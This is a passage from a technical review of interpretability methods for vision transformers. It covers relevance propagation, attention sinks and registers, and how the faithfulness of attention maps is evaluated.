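AttnLRP, short for attention-aware layer-wise relevance propagation, keeps the original aim of dividing the score but drops the rollout step. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main sources of unreliable relevance. The intermediate method it describes treats the attention weights as constants, so all relevance passes through the values. A patch gets credit for the information that attention moved from it, but the queries and keys get none for directing attention there. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based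 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the feed-forward blocks.

AttnLRP has a rule for each of these parts. When attention multiplies a weight by a value, each receives half the relevance of the product. For example, if a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5 produce 4, with a relevance of 4, the weight and the value receive 2 each. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the query and key that produced the match:

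R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ))

Here zᵢ is the match before the softmax and aᵢ is the attention weight after it. This step does not conserve all the relevance. If every match is zero, the softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of its output cannot come from the matches. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a constant term. They report that earlier rules, which forced all the relevance back onto the inputs, could make the values explode.

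In the feed-forward networks, the linear layers use the proportional rule, and the nonlinear function between them passes relevance through unchanged. Normalisation layers also pass it through unchanged.

Vision transformers need a further adjustment, because the proportional rule gives noisy maps over many layers. AttnLRP reduces the noise with a setting called γ, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. If contributions of 3 and −2 produce an output of 1 with a relevance of 1, the proportional rule assigns them 3 and −2, while γ = 1 assigns them 1.5 and −0.5. The amount of negative evidence in a map therefore depends partly on the user's choice of γ. After a search, Achtibat and colleagues chose 0.25 for the layer that embeds the patches and 0.05 for the other linear layers outside the attention modules, but they warn that other models may need different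 values. The linear layers inside the attention modules keep the proportional rule.

The result is a signed score for every pixel with respect to a chosen class, at a finer resolution than rollout's patch grid. Computing these scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass with a standard memory-saving technique, whereas hiding each of 196 patches in turn takes 196 forward passes. Like rollout, the calculation needs the full attention matrices, so Achtibat and colleagues could not use FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the same rules to language models that accept images.

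Splitting relevance equally between factors makes the explanation depend on the order of calculation, as You and colleagues demonstrate with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the factor 4 receives half the relevance, and the three inputs end up with 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they end up with 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. Setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24, so the separate deletion effects add up to 72, and no division of 24 can match them. A method that divides a score must also divide whatever the inputs produced together, so the problem of joint effects arises here too.

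AttnLRP also leaves out position. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance due to a token's position. In a vision transformer, the lost relevance would be the part of a prediction that depends on where a patch is in the image rather than on its colours.

### Accounting for how tokens change

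TokenTM also starts from rollout and adds a measure of how each layer changes the tokens. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) describe an attention layer as adding transformed tokens to the original ones. In each head, the value and output matrices turn a token Eⱼ into a transformed token Ẽⱼ, and the attention weight scales the result. Wu and colleagues argue that the weight alone misrepresents a patch's contribution if the transformation makes the patch's vector much shorter or longer.

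TokenTM therefore multiplies each weight by the ratio of the two lengths, ‖Ẽⱼ‖ / ‖Eⱼ‖. If patch 1 has a weight of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.1, its product is 0.08. If patch 2 has a weight of 0.1 and a ratio of 2, its product is 0.2, and it moves ahead. A second factor compares directions:

NECC(j) = exp(cos(Eⱼ, Ẽⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(Eₖ, Ẽₖ))

The exponential keeps this factor positive. The factor is larger for tokens that keep their direction, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the new token still reflects the original. But a layer may well add new information to a token by changing its direction, and the factor would then reduce that token's score.

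For attention layers, TokenTM also multiplies by the positive part of the gradient of the class probability, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix. For feed-forward layers, it uses only the length and direction factors, because these layers don't move information between tokens. To produce the final map, it multiplies the results from all the layers together and scales each patch by the length of its initial token.

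The direction factors add up to 1 over all tokens, so with 197 tokens they average about 0.005. If a feed-forward layer's output for a token is a vector of the same length as the original, the formula changes that token's entries in the map by only about half a percent. The formula therefore includes the feed-forward layers, but they usually have little effect on the map, even when they change the tokens substantially.

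Wu and colleagues say that earlier attention-based methods overlook the transformed tokens. That is true of rollout but less so of gradient-weighted attention, whose gradients already contain the value vectors. Like gradient-weighted attention, TokenTM removes evidence against the class and needs a backward pass. It must also calculate the length and direction of every transformed token in every head.

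### Filtering attention statistically

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep the attention weights as the main signal and try to remove noise from them. Their method, RFEM, performs rollout separately for each head number, so the third heads of all layers form one map and the fourth heads another. For each map, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ, then sets every value of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and the rest to 0. It multiplies each filtered map by the highest value in the unfiltered one and adds up the results. The user chooses K, and a higher K keeps fewer patches. Like the variance score for patch interactions, the final map depends on how the heads are numbered.

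The threshold adapts to the spread of each head's values, so it doesn't suppress heads with flat attention, although Ayyar and colleagues expect it to. With K = 1, a head with values 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 gets the same filtered map as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, with only the last value kept in each. A later step weights the two heads by 0.11 and 0.9, which reduces the flat head's influence.

The basic version needs no backward pass, but it ignores the values, the feed-forward networks, the sign of a contribution and the class. A second version multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before combining the layers, which makes the map specific to a class. Its published formula keeps negative products, so two negative connections on one path can multiply to a positive value and appear as support.

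The filter keeps rare, strong attention on the assumption that it marks the informative patches. Achtibat and colleagues describe an earlier modification of rollout, by Gildenblat, that instead treats the strongest attention weights as noise and sets them to zero. Ayyar and colleagues want explanations that are plausible as well as faithful, and a sparse map is easier to read. But if a patch of empty background draws unusually strong attention, their filter will keep it and remove weaker signals from the object.

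## Why does attention gather on uninformative patches?

In many vision transformers, a few patches of blank sky or wall receive more attention than the object in the photograph. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a lot of attention but carries little information relevant to the query. Whether an attention map should show these tokens depends on what they do inside the model.

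### High-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the bright background spots in attention maps to tokens whose vectors have an unusually large norm, or length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have an output norm below 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a classifier trained with labels, also produce high-norm tokens, but DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, does not.

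In the 40-layer DINOv2 model, these tokens separate from the rest around layer 15, and they emerge only after a third of training. They usually lie in uniform background, on patches that closely resemble their four neighbours, so the model can discard what such a patch shows and lose little information about the image.

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test what the tokens contain. A probe recovered the patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and it also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. However, high-norm tokens held more information about the whole image. On a test of aircraft types, a classifier given a single patch token was right 79.1% of the time with a high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary one, compared with 87.3% for the class token. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, with 69.0% for high-norm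 tokens and 65.8% for ordinary ones.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes are good evidence of storage but not of retrieval, since the model may never use the information that the probes decode.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main results but found high-norm tokens in small models too. It also found that a patch in DINOv2 Large can dominate the attention map without having an unusual norm. High-norm tokens and attention sinks therefore overlap but are not the same.

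### Registers, trained and untrained

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Like the class token, a register corresponds to no patch and starts from a learned vector, but the model discards its final vector. In models trained with registers, the high norms moved from the patches to the registers, and the bright spots disappeared from the maps. One register was enough to remove the spots, but Darcet and colleagues used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default.

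| Model | ImageNet accuracy, without → with registers | Segmentation score | Object discovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The large gains are in object discovery, where an algorithm locates objects from the patches' features without labels. The exception is OpenCLIP, for which the algorithm used the value vectors. These looked clean even without registers, although the keys and queries did not. The value matrix had apparently filtered out whatever made the tokens extreme.

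Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, obtained similar results without retraining. In OpenCLIP, they found that fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward network of layer 6 seem to drive the high norms, and that strong attention to the affected patches follows in later layers. To move a high norm to a chosen position, they copied each of these neurons' highest activation there and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. They then added an empty token to the input and moved the high norms to it.

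This test-time register left OpenCLIP's accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. In DINOv2, it raised the object discovery score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. But when Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without providing a new location for the high-norm token, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%. The model needs a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be on any particular patch.

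Jiang and colleagues also used the method to hide misleading text from CLIP, which can misclassify an object that has another object's name written on it. Moving the high norms onto the patches with the text cut the success rate of such attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, which confirms that a patch's own content is largely lost when its token becomes an outlier.

Registers don't remove every oddity of background patches. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box. It did so 42.7% of the time for a standard vision transformer and 41.5% with registers, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. They attribute this to "lazy aggregation", in which the model spreads information about the object into the plentiful background. Training can succeed this way because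 image-level labels don't indicate where the object is and attention connects all patches. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer raised a smaller model's score from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

This account fits the earlier finding that grass patches can decode as "dog". It explains sinks less convincingly because the score measures similarity rather than attention. The score was also low from the start of training, whereas the high-norm tokens in DINOv2 emerged much later.

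### How softmax produces sinks

A token's attention weights always add up to 1, so it must attend somewhere even if no other token holds anything useful to it. Suppose a head detects wheels and the image has none. If the query's score with each of the 196 patches is 0 before the softmax, each patch receives a weight of 1/196. The head then adds the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, which is unlikely to be helpful.

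Now suppose one patch is a sink with a score of 10, while the other 195 stay at 0. The sink's weight is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 195) = 0.991. If ordinary value vectors have a length of 5 and the sink's has a length of 0.1, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.1 and all the other patches together contribute at most 0.009 × 5 = 0.04. The head's output is close to zero, although its attention map shows one bright patch. If one of the ordinary patches instead shows a wheel and scores 12, it receives a weight of 0.88 and the sink's weight drops to 0.12. The same head can therefore stay inactive for one query and fetch information for another.

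*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training a single attention head to output zero for some tokens and copy the rest. The head learned to use a sink with a value vector near zero. The paper also found many such "no-op" sinks in the giant DINOv2 model, mainly in early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length.

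They also found a second kind, mainly in deeper layers, which looks like the first in an attention map. These "broadcast" sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them.

Interventions distinguished no-op sinks from broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the final patch tokens, but blocking attention to the sink changed them much more. Without the sink, the softmax spreads the weight over the other 195 patches, as in the example above, and the unwanted average returns. For broadcast sinks, both interventions had a large effect. Substituting the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect, so these heads seem to broadcast mostly the same information for every image.

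Fesser and colleagues then trained models with gates, which let a head scale down its own output. The no-op sinks disappeared, as the softmax explanation predicts, but the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Registers took over both roles. No single cause is likely to explain the sinks in every model, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models.

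### Visual sinks in vision-language models

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that the same few visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 receive strong attention whether the model is processing the word "knife" or "cup". These tokens have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the token that marks the beginning of the text, a well-known sink in language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues divide the value in each of these dimensions by the root mean square of the token's whole vector, and count the token as a sink if either result has an absolute value of at least 20.

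Blocking the text tokens' attention to these visual sinks barely affected performance, but blocking their attention to the same number of random visual tokens reduced it considerably. The sinks also added much shorter vectors to the residual stream than other visual tokens did.

Kang and colleagues therefore treated the sinks' attention as a surplus. Their method takes 60% of the attention that a head gives to all sinks, in both the text and the image, and divides it among the other visual tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Suppose a head gives 0.5 to sinks, 0.3 and 0.1 to two ordinary visual tokens, and 0.1 to other text. The method moves 0.3 from the sinks to the two visual tokens, which rise to 0.525 and 0.175.

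This raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a test of questions about images, and from 3.3 to 9.3 on MMVP, a test of visual details. But it worked only in heads that already gave most of their image attention to tokens other than sinks. When Kang and colleagues applied it to every head, the model could no longer generate answers and scored zero. Evidently, much of the attention on sinks can't be moved without harm, because it keeps heads from adding information when they should add none.

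Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, offer a reason why visual sinks can be removed. They studied ten VLMs and found that a visual sink's key vector points in nearly the same direction as that of the main text sink. When they gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of all attention within the image.

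They then removed this direction from the visual sinks' keys. Before the edit, the visual sinks had held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. After it, in four models with ordinary full attention, most of the freed weight went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points. A head in a VLM can therefore lose its visual sink and still do nothing. In the softmax example, two sinks with a score of 10 would each take almost half the weight, and if one were removed, the other would take nearly all of it.

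The Gemma-4 models behave differently. Most of their layers attend only to a limited window of earlier tokens, so in those layers the question tokens are too far from the text sink to attend to it. Visual tokens become sinks instead, but they have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing these tokens changes the model's output.

Some sinks come from the image encoder instead. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5, three to five high-norm tokens per image pass from the encoder into the language model, where they receive about seven times as much attention as ordinary visual tokens. These tokens have large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which Kang and colleagues' test does not check. With only these tokens as visual input, the model did well on questions about the overall scene, but it answered questions about local detail better without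 them.

Kang and colleagues' method may have strengthened some of these encoder sinks, because it treats them as ordinary tokens and gives more attention to ordinary tokens with high weights. Zhang and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it receives at least 100 times the average attention at one layer, so their finding that sinks hardly matter may not apply to the weaker sinks that Luo and colleagues studied.

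### Noise or working storage?

If an attention map is meant to show which patches supplied information, it is reasonable to treat the bright spot from a no-op sink as noise. But removing the spot can create a new error. Suppose a head gives 0.99 to a sink and 0.002 to a patch of dog fur. Deleting the sink and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 raises the fur's weight to 0.2, so an inactive head now appears to attend to the dog. Zhang and colleagues' edit had a similar effect on the ranking of patches. Before the edit, the most-attended visual token was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, although the object received no more attention than before.

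The case for working storage is strongest in large models with registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the class token's attention in the last layer of DINOv2 to either the patches or the registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the giant model, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did. For one photograph with a clean, sensible-looking attention map, the output from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were unrelated. The map omitted the registers, which supplied most of the information.

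That information must have come from the patches at earlier layers. An attention map of the last layer can leave out this earlier transfer, so the result does not show that the model failed to use the image.

Registers do hold details of the particular image. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a network to reconstruct photographs from DINOv2's tokens. The network recovered some colour and texture but few objects from four registers alone. When they replaced a photograph's registers with those from a recoloured copy but kept its patch tokens, the reconstruction's average colour moved about halfway to the copy's. Like the probe results, these results are evidence only of what the tokens encode.

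These results seem to conflict with Fesser and colleagues' finding that broadcast sinks send nearly the same vector for every image, but that study measured the effect on patch tokens, while Lappe and Giese measured what reached the class token. A register may well send a constant to the patches and a summary of the image to the class token, through different heads. The length of a sink's value vector can identify a no-op, but only swapping that vector between images and measuring the output being studied can distinguish a constant from stored information.

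## Do attention maps explain what a vision transformer predicts?

The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with text models, and most of the arguments carry over to images.

### The dispute over text models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers that encode each word as a vector and then combine the vectors with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

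Neither held consistently. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between attention weights and the effect of removing each word was 0.34. In a simpler network, whose word vectors contained nothing about neighbouring words, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.67. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the original network mixes information between words before the attention layer, as a vision transformer does with patches.

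Very different attention weights could also give the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the predicted score at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention provides an explanation, not the only possible one. They also objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter were able to train whole models that made the same predictions with different attention, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's alternatives.

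Wiegreffe and Pinter then imposed the attention weights on a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative model's weights. The original weights therefore held information about which words mattered. But on a task about types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the reported weak correlations convincing.

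In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only the weaker claim that an attention weight reflects the importance of the vector it applies to, whatever that vector contains. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the highest weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of test documents on each of four datasets. Removing weights from highest to lowest usually changed the decision with fewer removals than removing them at random. For 10 of 16 models, ordering the removals by gradient instead of by weight changed the decision with even fewer removals in more than half of the documents.

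These experiments showed that attention can be informative about a model's predictions even when other methods explain them better. They are not conclusive for vision transformers, which have many attention layers and a residual stream that bypasses them, but tests on images have mostly found the same.

### Removing and restoring patches

A deletion curve plots the model's probability for a class as patches are removed from the image, starting with the one the map ranks highest. Suppose an image has four patches and the probability of "dog" starts at 0.9. If removing the patches in one map's order lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area under the curve, which is its average height, is 0.275. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is 0.725. A lower area is better because it means the map ranked the important patches first.

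An insertion curve starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area under the curve indicates a better ranking. Some researchers also remove the lowest-ranked patches first, which should have little effect on the prediction at the start. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports all of these measures for a Base vision transformer on ImageNet.

*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches one at a time in both orders and subtracted one area from the other. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.269, relevance propagation 0.340 and a method that combines attention with gradients 0.369. The paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382. The gap between rollout and relevance propagation was much larger on a two-class task, where they scored 0.148 and 0.403.

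Rollout gives the same map for every class, which may explain part of this gap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined this with a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. On 116 test scans, the deletion area was 0.512 for random maps, 0.407 for raw attention, 0.413 for rollout and 0.336 for rollout weighted by gradients. Averaging the gradient-weighted maps over the three classes raised the area to 0.409, no better than raw attention.

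This suggests that gradients help mainly by identifying the evidence for a particular class. However, the averaged maps also used the absolute values of the gradients instead of only the positive ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

### Checking the direction of the effect

A patch can have a large effect on a prediction by counting against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this by removing the feature with the largest score, positive or negative, and measuring the change in the model's confidence:

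ΔC = f(x) − f(x without the feature)

A patch with a positive score should have a positive ΔC. Suppose a map gives its highest score to a cat's ear, but hiding the ear raises the probability of "dog" from 0.6 to 0.7. Then ΔC is −0.1, and the map fails the test for that image.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to models that process text and models that answer questions about images, but not to vision transformers that classify images. For the transformers that receive image regions from a separate object detector, raw attention failed 45.4% of the time and rollout 43.4%, compared with 46.8% for random scores. Relevance weighted by gradients failed 26.5% of the time and gradient-weighted attention 21.2%.

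They attribute the poor results of raw attention to its lack of negative scores, but that can only be part of the reason. On one dataset of questions about images, multiplying attention by the absolute value of the gradient, which also gives no negative scores, reduced the failure rate from 40% to 25%. Using the signed gradient reduced it to 6%. So gradients helped both by picking out a more relevant feature and by giving the direction of its effect.

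The test checks only one feature per input, so a map can pass even if every other score is wrong. In a vision transformer with 196 patches, removing one patch may also change the confidence so little that the sign of the change is mostly noise.

### Comparing scores with effects

Deletion curves depend only on how a map ranks the patches. A map that scores two patches at 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them at 0.51 and 0.49. The deletion test also removes patches cumulatively, which hides the effect of each group. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient to address both problems.

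They sort the pixels by score and divide them into ten equal groups. They then replace one group at a time with the image's average colour and record how far the model's confidence falls. For every pair of groups, they take the difference between the total scores, adding it if the higher-scoring group has at least as large an effect on confidence and subtracting it otherwise. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences gives a coefficient between −1 and 1, where higher is better.

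Suppose three groups have total scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the falls in confidence are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so that pair contributes −0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and contribute 0.5 and 0.2. The coefficient is 0.4/1.0 = 0.4. Random scores give zero on average, because each pair is equally likely to be in either order.

Wu and colleagues tested ten methods with three vision transformers on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. The older measures sometimes ranked random maps above established methods, while the new coefficient always placed random maps near zero. On ImageNet, raw attention from the last layer scored 0.184. Combining all layers scored 0.245, adding gradients to the last layer scored 0.378, and doing both gave the highest score, 0.456.

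The table compares these results with those of the violation test and the breast MRI study. The gradient-weighted methods differ slightly between studies.

| Map | Violation rate (lower is better) | Salience-guided coefficient (higher is better) | Deletion area, breast MRI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.468 | about 0 | 0.512 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.184 | 0.407 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.245 | 0.413 |
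| Relevance weighted by gradients | 0.265 | 0.390 | not tested |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.212 | 0.456 | 0.336 |

Attention alone finds influential patches better than chance, but it is a poor guide to whether those patches support the prediction. Adding gradients improves its results on all three tests. How relevance propagation ranks depends on the version. A basic version scored only 0.012 on the coefficient, while one that takes relevance from the last layer's attention heads scored 0.307.

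Other rankings are less stable. Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that weights a layer's features by their gradients, scored only 0.114 on the coefficient but tied for the best deletion area in the breast MRI study. Rankings also change with the number of groups. ATTCAT scored slightly below raw attention with five groups (0.318 against 0.320) but far above it with twenty (0.362 against 0.141). The coefficient also depends on the sizes of the scores, so squaring every score in a map can change the result even if the patches stay in the same order.

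*DAVE* (2026) compares its method with AttnLRP and other methods that use gradients or relevance, but not with raw attention or rollout. It counts a flatter deletion curve as better, which makes sense only if the least important pixels are removed first. Its scores therefore can't be compared with areas under the deletion curve from tests where a steeper drop is better.

Even with the same maps and the same removal order, changing how the score is reported can reverse a conclusion. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared explanations of a vision transformer before and after removing many of its weights. After the smaller model was retrained with distillation, the maps' advantage over random maps on insertion rose by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. But when the paper divided the insertion area by the model's confidence in the complete image, the score fell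 in both cases.

### Stability under small changes

An attention map looks unreliable if it moves from a dog to the lawn after an image change too small for a person to notice, while the prediction stays the same. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure stability by the share of the top k positions that remain in the top k after such a change. If three of the top four patches stay in the top four, the overlap is 0.75. They call a model's attention faithful only if both this overlap and the predicted probabilities are stable for all changes up to a given size.

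To achieve this, they add random noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images, before passing the image to the classifier. They prove that enough noise guarantees the required stability. They tested the method on maps from gradient-weighted relevance, with an attacker allowed to change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The method reduced the area under the accuracy curve after removing the highest-ranked pixels from 38.1 to 15.3, where lower is better. Each round of noise and denoising takes about 0.32 seconds per image, so the 100,000 repetitions that Hu and colleagues mention as an example would take nearly nine hours if run one after another.

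Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The main comparison lists a different classification accuracy for each explanation method, such as 78% for raw attention and 79% for rollout, although neither method changes the classifier.

Stability is also different from faithfulness. A map that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable, whatever the model does. A small change may make the model rely on different patches without changing its prediction, and a faithful map should then change. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image models and found that rollout maps were consistently stable but located objects poorly.

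### Learning which patches to hide

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) finds the patches that a prediction needs without using attention weights. It uses small networks, called gates, that read the patch vectors before the first layer and after every layer. Each gate gives every patch a value between 0 and 1, and the product of a patch's values determines how much of it stays visible. The method trains the gates to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the predicted probabilities for all classes close to the original ones.

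Vision DiffMask tests its method on a task with a known answer. A vision transformer learned to count the red squares in a 3 by 3 grid with 100% accuracy. It needs only the red squares or only the others, since either set determines the count. In the published examples, the method always highlighted one of these sets, while rollout, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted relevance sometimes did not. The task also illustrates Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

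On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Vision DiffMask did best when the lowest-ranked patches were removed first. Its area under the accuracy curve was 21.8, compared with 17.8 for rollout and 17.1 for gradient-weighted relevance. This test favours Vision DiffMask because it resembles what the method learns to do in training. Vision DiffMask did worse than gradient-weighted relevance when the highest-ranked patches were removed first, scoring 12.9 against 9.8 on a test where a lower area is better. It tends to sort patches into needed and not needed, with little ranking inside each group.

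Training can also fail, and the gates may end up hiding the whole image or nothing at all, depending on their random starting values. The outline of the hidden area could itself reveal the class. If the visible patches form the shape of an aeroplane, for example, the classifier might recognise that shape without using the patches' contents.

### What should replace a removed patch?

Images with missing regions are unlike the training data, which can distort any test that removes patches. Poolpol and colleagues repeated the deletion test with different replacements to measure this effect. With black patches, the areas for all the methods, including random maps, lay between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely distinguished between them. One method did slightly worse than random. When Poolpol and colleagues blocked attention to the removed patches instead, random maps scored 0.512 and the other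 methods between 0.336 and 0.417. The top-ranked method also changed with the replacement, from gradient-weighted rollout with black patches to Grad-CAM with white ones.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found the same problem on a standard vision transformer. It evaluated 6,000 explanations with nine replacements and concluded that deletion rankings depend too heavily on the replacement to be reliable. Insertion rankings were somewhat more stable. More realistic replacements still involve choices. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that blurring a region or filling it with generated content requires settings that can cause their own problems.

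Vision transformers offer another solution, since they process a set of tokens and can run with some missing. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposed dropping the tokens of removed patches instead of painting over them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly hidden images that a convolutional network misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly when the hidden tokens are dropped. Vision DiffMask instead learns a replacement vector during training, because a vision transformer treats a black patch as information rather than as missing input.

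Dropping tokens is probably the best of these options, but if the removed patch is an attention sink, previously inactive heads may start adding information. The output could then change a great deal even if the patch showed only sky.

Researchers can instead remove the highlighted regions from the training images and retrain the model, so that missing regions are no longer unusual. Poolpol and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that used this approach, in which several explanation methods did little better than random. But the retrained model may learn to use evidence that the original one ignored, so the result reflects the data more than the original model.

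### Redundant patches

Deleting one region at a time can also miss redundant patches, such as a dog's head and body when either is enough for the prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most-attended part of a text rarely changed the decision, and they suspected a similar cause, since several sentences may each reveal the text's topic.

Cumulative deletion partly solves this, because the confidence falls once both the head and the body are gone. Insertion does better, because restoring either one to an empty image raises the confidence. Deletion therefore measures which patches are necessary given what remains, while insertion measures which are sufficient, and a map can do well on one test and badly on the other.

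The salience-guided coefficient is more sensitive to redundancy because it removes one group at a time. If the head and the body fall into different groups, removing either alone has almost no effect, and small fluctuations determine whether each comparison with a background group counts for or against the map. Shapley values average over many sets of visible patches, so they would credit both the head and the body, but they require much more computation.

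### Agreement with expert boxes

Many studies compare the map with a box that a person drew around the object, without removing anything. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) did this for polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and bone abnormalities in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*. They trained a Base vision transformer from four starting points on each dataset, which gave 16 models. Medical experts marked the diseased region in 50 images per dataset.

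Chung and colleagues conclude that attention maps generally beat Grad-CAM but lose to gradient-weighted relevance. The second finding depends on the measure. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point lies inside the expert's box. Last-layer attention beat gradient-weighted relevance on this measure for 10 of the 16 models, lost for four and tied for two. Gradient-weighted relevance won for 13 models when the measure was overlap between the expert's box and a box around the top 5% of the map. Attention beat Grad-CAM for 14 models in the pointing game and for 15 on overlap.

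These scores measure plausibility, as a comparison with a hand-drawn outline does. Chung and colleagues themselves warn that spurious correlations can make the scores misleading. They also found that large boxes inflate the scores, and they recommend pixel-level outlines.

Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored highest against bounding boxes on most of the vision transformers. Using pixel-level outlines, they showed that these scores mostly reflected how easy the boxes were to hit.

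An attention map's agreement with human judgments of importance may reveal little about how a model makes its decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared an ordinary vision transformer with one trained to align its gradient maps with the regions that people consider important. The two models' gradient maps differed greatly, but their attention rollouts matched the human maps about equally well, with correlations of 0.393 for the ordinary model and 0.38 for the aligned one.

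## Can an image representation be split into meaningful components?

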